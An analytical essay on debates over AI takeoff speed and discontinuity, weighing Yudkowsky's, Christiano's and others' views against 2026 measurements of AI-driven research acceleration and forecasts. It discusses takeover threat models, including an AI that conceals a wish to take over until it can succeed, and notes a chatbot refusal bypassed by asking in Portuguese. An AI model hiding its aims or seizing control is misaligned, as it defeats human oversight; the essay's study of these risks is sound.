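Yudkowsky had defended that step the month before, in the comments on MIRI's *The Problem*, an introduction to the risk of extinction from AI. He compared an AI to a dragon raised in a city. However much its keepers learn from the baby dragon, at some point it will be strong enough to burn the city down, and what they learned has to work on the adult the first time. He said this would still be true if the dragon took ten years to grow instead of a day, or if there were a hundred dragons.

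Yudkowsky's dragon shows that people were using "discontinuity" in two ways. MacAskill meant a jump in capability, and so did Collier when she called Sable's awakening a break with earlier systems. The dragon's strength increases by the same amount every day, and the only abrupt change is that on one of those days a mistake becomes fatal. Similarly, if an AI's ability rises by one point a month and it needs 80 points to take over the world, the step from 79 to 80 is no bigger than the others.

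"One shot" was similarly ambiguous. Harms compared superintelligence to an asteroid on course for Earth. People would get only one chance to deflect it, but what they had learned from earlier spacecraft would still be useful. By that definition, continuous progress doesn't provide a second shot, because practice on weaker AIs is not an attempt to align a superintelligence. Collier was thinking of practice when she said there would be more than one shot. MacAskill quoted Christiano's earlier complaint that Yudkowsky conflated two claims: that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, and that they can't learn anything about it from earlier failures. Christiano agreed with the first claim but not the second.

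These parts of the dispute were mostly about wording. Collier accepted that a superintelligence able to take over is, by definition, able to take over. Harms accepted that studying weaker systems would help. He also denied that Yudkowsky considered current research irrelevant to superintelligence, and said Yudkowsky thought it would be insufficient. MacAskill, replying to Bensinger, asked how anyone could be so sure of that, given that AIs close to human level might help with the work. Replacing "irrelevant" with "insufficient" corrects a misunderstanding about Yudkowsky's view, but it doesn't answer MacAskill's question.

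Part of the remaining disagreement is about whether there is a definite point of danger. Collier argued that an AI's ability to take over depends on the rest of the world as well as on the AI. It may need long laboratory experiments, and people and other AIs will respond to what it does. In the example above, the 80-point threshold would rise as defenses improved, and an AI with 80 points might have a small chance of success rather than a certain one. Several attempts could then fail before one succeeded, and those failures would give people much better evidence than a baby dragon does.

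The other factual question is whether safety methods that work on AIs too weak to take over will keep working on stronger ones. Shlegeris granted that nobody can remove all risk from this step, but he said that Yudkowsky needed to show that the methods would probably fail. A machine built in America usually works in Australia. He suggested comparing the level of ability at which AIs start wanting to take over with the level at which they could do it:

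- If the wish comes much earlier, researchers can study it in AIs that are too weak to succeed, and see which remedies work.
- If it comes much later, people will have very capable AIs that aren't plotting against them and can help with alignment.
- If the two come close together, there may be little time for either. Yudkowsky's AI that waits until it can hide everything creates a further problem, because the wish could come early without anyone noticing it.

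Shlegeris saw no strong reason to expect the two levels to be close, though he admitted that his arguments were not very robust. The defender of the book in Collier's comments had some evidence on the other side. In 2022, companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, but in 2024 users could still get them by asking in Portuguese. The chatbots still had the knowledge, and their training to refuse had not carried over to a new situation. This failure killed nobody, though, and developers could see it and try to correct it.

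Even useful lessons might come too slowly. One commenter on *I enjoyed most of IABIED* compared the plan of using AIs to speed up alignment research to going from alchemy to a successful first Moon landing in about three years. But a critic of MIRI in the dragon exchange thought three years with AIs near human level would make a takeover about three times less likely. People also have to act on what they learn. A commenter on *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* cited the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because cold rubber seals failed to hold back hot gas. The failure was abrupt, but engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights and had argued against launching in the cold.

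*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* takes the hope for gradual progress furthest, proposing that each generation of AIs align a slightly more capable successor so that no system ever has to align one vastly smarter than itself. Such a chain has a multiplication factor, like the nuclear pile. If each generation passes on 90% of the flaws it inherited, about 12% remain after twenty generations. If each generation adds more flaws than it removes, so that its successor has 110% as many, the number grows almost sevenfold over the same period. The steps in capability are equally small in both cases, and nobody yet knows which would happen.

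## Whether takeoff has begun, and whose forecast the record supports

AI improved fairly steadily in the years after Christiano published *Takeoff speeds* in 2018. In 2024 and 2025, people on LessWrong argued over whether this supported his forecast of a slow takeoff. One user thought it did, because AI was already contributing to AI research by writing code, helping to design chips and generating training data. The user guessed that AI did closer to 20% than 1% of their own work, and could not imagine a magical threshold between automating 99.99% of a job and automating all of it.

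An opponent replied that nobody had predicted a jump at this stage. Believers in fast takeoff expected sudden progress only once AI could do AI research and improve itself. The opponent admitted to mild surprise at how smooth progress had been so far, but said the old debate had mostly been about something else. They also offered to bet at two to one against Christiano's four-year doubling, because AI's abilities were growing much faster than its economic value.

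Each of them had a point, because they were testing different claims. If AI helps with research long before it can do all of it, Christiano's view that weaker versions come first gains support. His economic forecast also requires those weaker versions to double world output.

In another exchange, one participant argued that takeoff in Christiano's sense hadn't started, so there had been little chance to learn how fast it would be. Another thought it had started, because existing programs, though not AGI, could do things that most people once thought would require AGI, and were speeding up programming and mathematics. The first participant answered that Christiano had expected AI that could raise growth to perhaps 50% a year to come years before AI that could raise it to 100%, so if takeoff had begun when AI had barely changed the world, it was the kind Christiano would call fast. This is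 a good reply to anyone who says that takeoff is under way and also cites the steady progress as evidence for Christiano's forecast.

In June 2025, Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started". He seems to have meant that a feedback loop had begun. In the same essay, he called the help that AI was giving researchers a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", and distinguished it from an AI updating its own code without people. He can't have meant Christiano's doublings or one system outgrowing the world's control, since neither had happened. None of the usual definitions of takeoff speed puts the start of takeoff at the beginning of such a loop.

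### How much room a slow takeoff has left

World output has not come close to doubling in any recent four-year period. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, by the government's revised estimate. At that rate, which is high for a rich country, its output would take more than 16 years to double.

Output hasn't doubled within one year either, so this takeoff doesn't yet count as slow or fast under the doubling criterion. But years of ordinary growth make an early four-year doubling harder to achieve. The table is based on world output growing 3% a year through 2026.

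| Four years ending in | Growth needed in the years after 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 83% in one year |
| 2028 | 37% a year for two years |
| 2029 | 25% a year for three years |
| 2030 | 19% a year for four years |

For example, if output doubled during 2028, the takeoff would count as slow only if output had grown by 83% in 2027. So Christiano's slow takeoff is still possible, but only if an enormous boom starts almost immediately or the one-year doubling is still several years away.

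### A year ahead of the old trend, or six

Continuity is harder to score because three sets of measurements published in November 2026 support different conclusions. One set measures time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks.

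The doubling time since 2019 has been roughly seven months, according to Williams. At that pace, one hour in March 2025 would have become about seven hours by November 2026. Models were therefore a little over a year ahead of the older trend, though the comparison is rough because the tasks changed.

A small METR team also spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October, studying internal test results, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. After a year at that rate, a company would be one year ahead of its old trend.

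The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative.

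The most dramatic figures came from OpenAI, which published the pretraining loss of 13 models. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then. A year of progress at the new rate equals about seven years at the old one, so it would leave OpenAI six years ahead of its earlier trend.

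Even six years is less than the ten-year jumps that, according to AI Impacts, seemed rare in any technology. METR also reads the change as a steeper slope, and AI Impacts did not strictly count faster growth as a discontinuity. But with so few models, a steeper slope is hard to distinguish from a jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's progress and thought it could show a substantial jump with the new Mythos family of models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Grace, who cared whether one system was much better than the one before it, would see a possible discontinuity in dprkay's version but not in a change of slope alone.

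The measures also give different dates for when anything unusual happened. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that they scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. In 2026, by contrast, the loss broke sharply from its trend but two capability indexes did not, as the Swedish news site Techkoll reported in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). To explain the gap, METR's researchers hypothesized that models differ in how much they gain from writing more text before they answer.

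A graph of loss therefore shows a break in 2026, while a graph of capability scores shows one in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Yudkowsky asked in 2021 what the vertical axis of a graph of AI progress would be. Researchers now have several good candidates, and whether progress looks continuous still depends on which one they choose.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

The line could get steeper because AI is improving AI, or because people found a better method and used it once. Only AI improving AI would be a reason to expect the line to keep getting steeper.

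Both companies' figures have ordinary explanations. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of human research all at once and took advantage of a compute overhang. If so, the drop in loss reflected progress that had been delayed. It would also be an example of the overhang that some advocates of short timelines hoped to avoid.

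The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist later raised a similar doubt about Anthropic in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of notes. OpenAI's capability scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale training in reasoning. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company had sped up once, so the industry as a whole had not doubled its speed twice. Nobody attributes OpenAI's speed-up to AI agents, so Anthropic's could be the same improvement a year later. This would also help explain why the estimate drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies.

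According to Lorica, METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought that other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. So a reasoning method could have started the speed-up, and AI could be sustaining it now. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted the reasons for the 80% figure.

Cotra also worked out how much faster individual researchers must be working if the estimate is right. Progress also comes from the computing power used for training, so doubling it through software alone requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labor. If the two count equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labor, so researchers must get four to nine times as much done. Good ideas also become harder to find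 as people use up the easy ones, so Cotra guessed that the necessary speed-up was now about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelvefold.

On these figures, speeding up researchers tenfold only doubles progress, because their experiments still need computers. Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed a similar constraint in 2021, when they talked about gatekeepers who hold back a field. But Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

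Christiano expected AI to double the speed of AI research while it was still far from overwhelming. One company now seems to be near that point, and human researchers are still at work there. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, however, and Christiano meant the whole field. Even so, this supports Christiano over Yudkowsky, who thought it would not be very surprising if a decisive prototype arrived without its predecessors having automated much research. Yudkowsky also expected world output to stay on trend until very late, and so far that forecast has held up fairly well too.

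### Ahead of *AI 2027*, and behind it

Kokotajlo's group has compared events with its scenario in two ways. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they revised to about 75% in July. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in November that events were five months ahead of the scenario.

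Both results can be right, because the earlier comparison covered many quantitative predictions and the later one covered only how much AI was speeding up AI progress. The group inferred from METR's work at Anthropic that AI was multiplying the pace of AI progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this happening by November at under 4%.

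The group responded by moving its forecasts earlier. Its main milestone is the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish member, had given this an even chance of happening before 2029. All the forecasters now expected it in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. Their methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

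That is a large change to base mostly on one report about one company, especially when the report's key evidence is secret. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was slightly more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and argued that people should have revised their views months earlier based on what the companies themselves were reporting.

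The wider forecasting record also favors people who expected rapid progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of events and found that experts, the public and people with excellent records in predicting world politics had all expected slower progress than occurred. Those who were too optimistic were mostly the heads of AI companies, and only slightly so. This is strong evidence about timelines but little evidence about takeoff, because someone could have underestimated progress on every benchmark and still be right that the economy will double over four years before it doubles over one.

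### When Bostrom's clock starts

Bostrom's interval runs from human-level AI to strong superintelligence, and people disagree about whether that interval has begun. AI's abilities turned out more uneven than most writers had imagined, so there is no obvious day when AI became as capable as a person.

Yudkowsky had long argued that the distance from a "village idiot" to Einstein was tiny on the full scale of possible minds, which suggested that AI would cross it quickly. On LessWrong, he confirmed that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from apparent village idiot to apparent Einstein. He still believed that there was a vast range of intelligence above Einstein. Another participant doubted that "village idiot" was a sensible description of current programs.

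Suppose that superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027. Someone who thinks chatbots reached a rough human level at the end of 2022 will say that takeoff lasted five years. Someone else may count only from when AI can beat top experts at virtually every task, which Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance of happening before 2028, and might say that takeoff lasted a month. Both takeoffs count as moderate or fast in Bostrom's terms, and the first person can already rule out fast.

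### Who is in front

No single system has outgrown the rest of the world's ability to control it, so there has been no hard takeoff in Yudkowsky's sense. The lead has also changed hands. In nostalgebraist's account, OpenAI sped up first and moved ahead of its rivals for a while, then Anthropic sped up, caught up and took the lead. Anthropic's speed-up came about a year after OpenAI's, a gap similar to the lead Hanson had imagined for the first project to emulate a brain.

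Hanson's forecast depended on whether improvements would spread. Anthropic evidently thinks some of its own would, because it told METR that its redactions removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". OpenAI, by contrast, published its loss figures. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that they give competitors a clearer picture of the company's progress, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

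Improvements could also spread by theft. Lifland and colleagues thought China would probably be able to steal the recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the finished model. Such theft would help keep one project from pulling far ahead, although Hanson had hoped improvements would spread through trade and common standards.

### Christiano in November 2026

Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board, gave his own forecast as a private citizen in an interview published on November 16 (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). He said there was a reasonable chance that companies would produce AI much better than humans at almost everything within a year. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development continued on its present course. He also saw a severe risk of AI taking over or disempowering humanity within 6 to 12 months, and considered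 this "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" for the next year, and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed.

His reason was the loop he and Yudkowsky had argued about. Companies are automating AI development, which gives them more and better labor for further AI development. In another passage, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he says the urgent task is to find out whether AI that could overthrow the government is three, six or twelve months away.

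If superintelligence came in 2027 and doubled world output the next year, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's own criterion, unless the 83% boom described above had occurred. That would count against his central forecast, in which very powerful AI arrives in an economy that weaker AI has already transformed, though in 2021 he gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance. Patel raised a related puzzle, asking why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled.

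Superintelligence in 2027 could lead to a slow takeoff, a fast one or an outcome that Christiano's test handles badly. Christiano wants companies to pause progress in algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. If they paused, or if they built a superintelligence and then restricted its use, the economy might still double over four years before it doubled in one, which his test counts as slow. An AI that seized power and killed everyone might leave no human output to measure.

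Christiano also said that "very little chance" remained of making the transition in a way that "looks smooth". He seems to have meant that it would be disorderly, not that he had given up his belief in continuous progress, because he had just said that people would probably need to slow the process down somehow. Mowshowitz thought that, apart from the dates, Christiano was describing almost the same world he might have described in 2016.

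### "Recursive self-improvement" has the same problem

"Recursive self-improvement", or RSI, became as ambiguous as "takeoff" as interest grew in whether the loop had started. Willison defines it loosely as AI systems helping to train their successors. In a July note, two researchers at METR (2026) found at least three meanings in use. Some people apply the term to any feedback from AI's abilities to its improvement. Others require feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and a stricter group requires the process to run without people.

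The difference between weak and strong feedback can be small at first. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability makes research 50% faster, but the next doubling takes 60% more research. Each doubling then takes about 7% longer than the last, and after ten more, a doubling takes nearly twice as long. If the next doubling takes only 40% more research, each one is about 7% quicker, and after ten more, a doubling takes half as long. Both cases are RSI in the loose sense, but only the second is RSI in the stronger sense. Neither meets the strictest definition as long as people choose the experiments. METR's researchers avoided RSI as a technical term and instead asked whether the feedback was strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration". They couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

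Yudkowsky meant something different again in 2008. He imagined an AI rewriting the algorithm it was running on, whereas today's models have no special insight into their own workings. Automated research might consist mostly of curating data, adjusting settings and building exercises for training the next model. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" refers to in such a process. He points to an experiment in which AI agents tackled questions from unpublished papers and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents managed the engineering but failed at research, because they didn't recognize when an approach had failed and they needed to start over. This result is a reason to doubt that faster progress on checkable tasks will extend to everything a researcher does, though companies are quickly replacing the models tested.

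Even people who agree about the loop may be predicting different events. Mowshowitz lists six things whose dates people give:

- when someone develops an AI with particular abilities
- when AI has some given effect on the physical world
- when human decisions can no longer change the outcome
- when AI takes over AI research and people are out of the loop
- when AIs are visibly in charge
- when everyone is dead

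A forecast of 2027 for automated research is compatible with a forecast of 2035 for large physical effects, but a headline could present them as rival dates for RSI. Mowshowitz grants that RSI has no single starting moment but still finds it useful to speak of a point when it has clearly begun. In September 2026, Narayanan went further, describing a series of steps from delegating tasks to AI to an intelligence explosion and arguing that each step is distinct from the next.

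A company can avoid the term by setting a numerical threshold. Anthropic's safety policy sets one for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to Cotra's summary, the threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra thought it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Estimates of the speedup range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, so people can still disagree about whether the pace has doubled.

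Forecasters can have much less to argue about when they state events plainly. In November 2026, Kokotajlo discussed the future with Ege Erdil, an AI researcher whose median date for full automation was 2040. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, found that the two agreed on much more than he had expected. They disagreed mainly about the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, which Erdil put at about 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. If it happens, the result will favor Kokotajlo's forecast by more than 2.5 to 1, and if it doesn't, it will favor Erdil's by more than 1.6 to 1.
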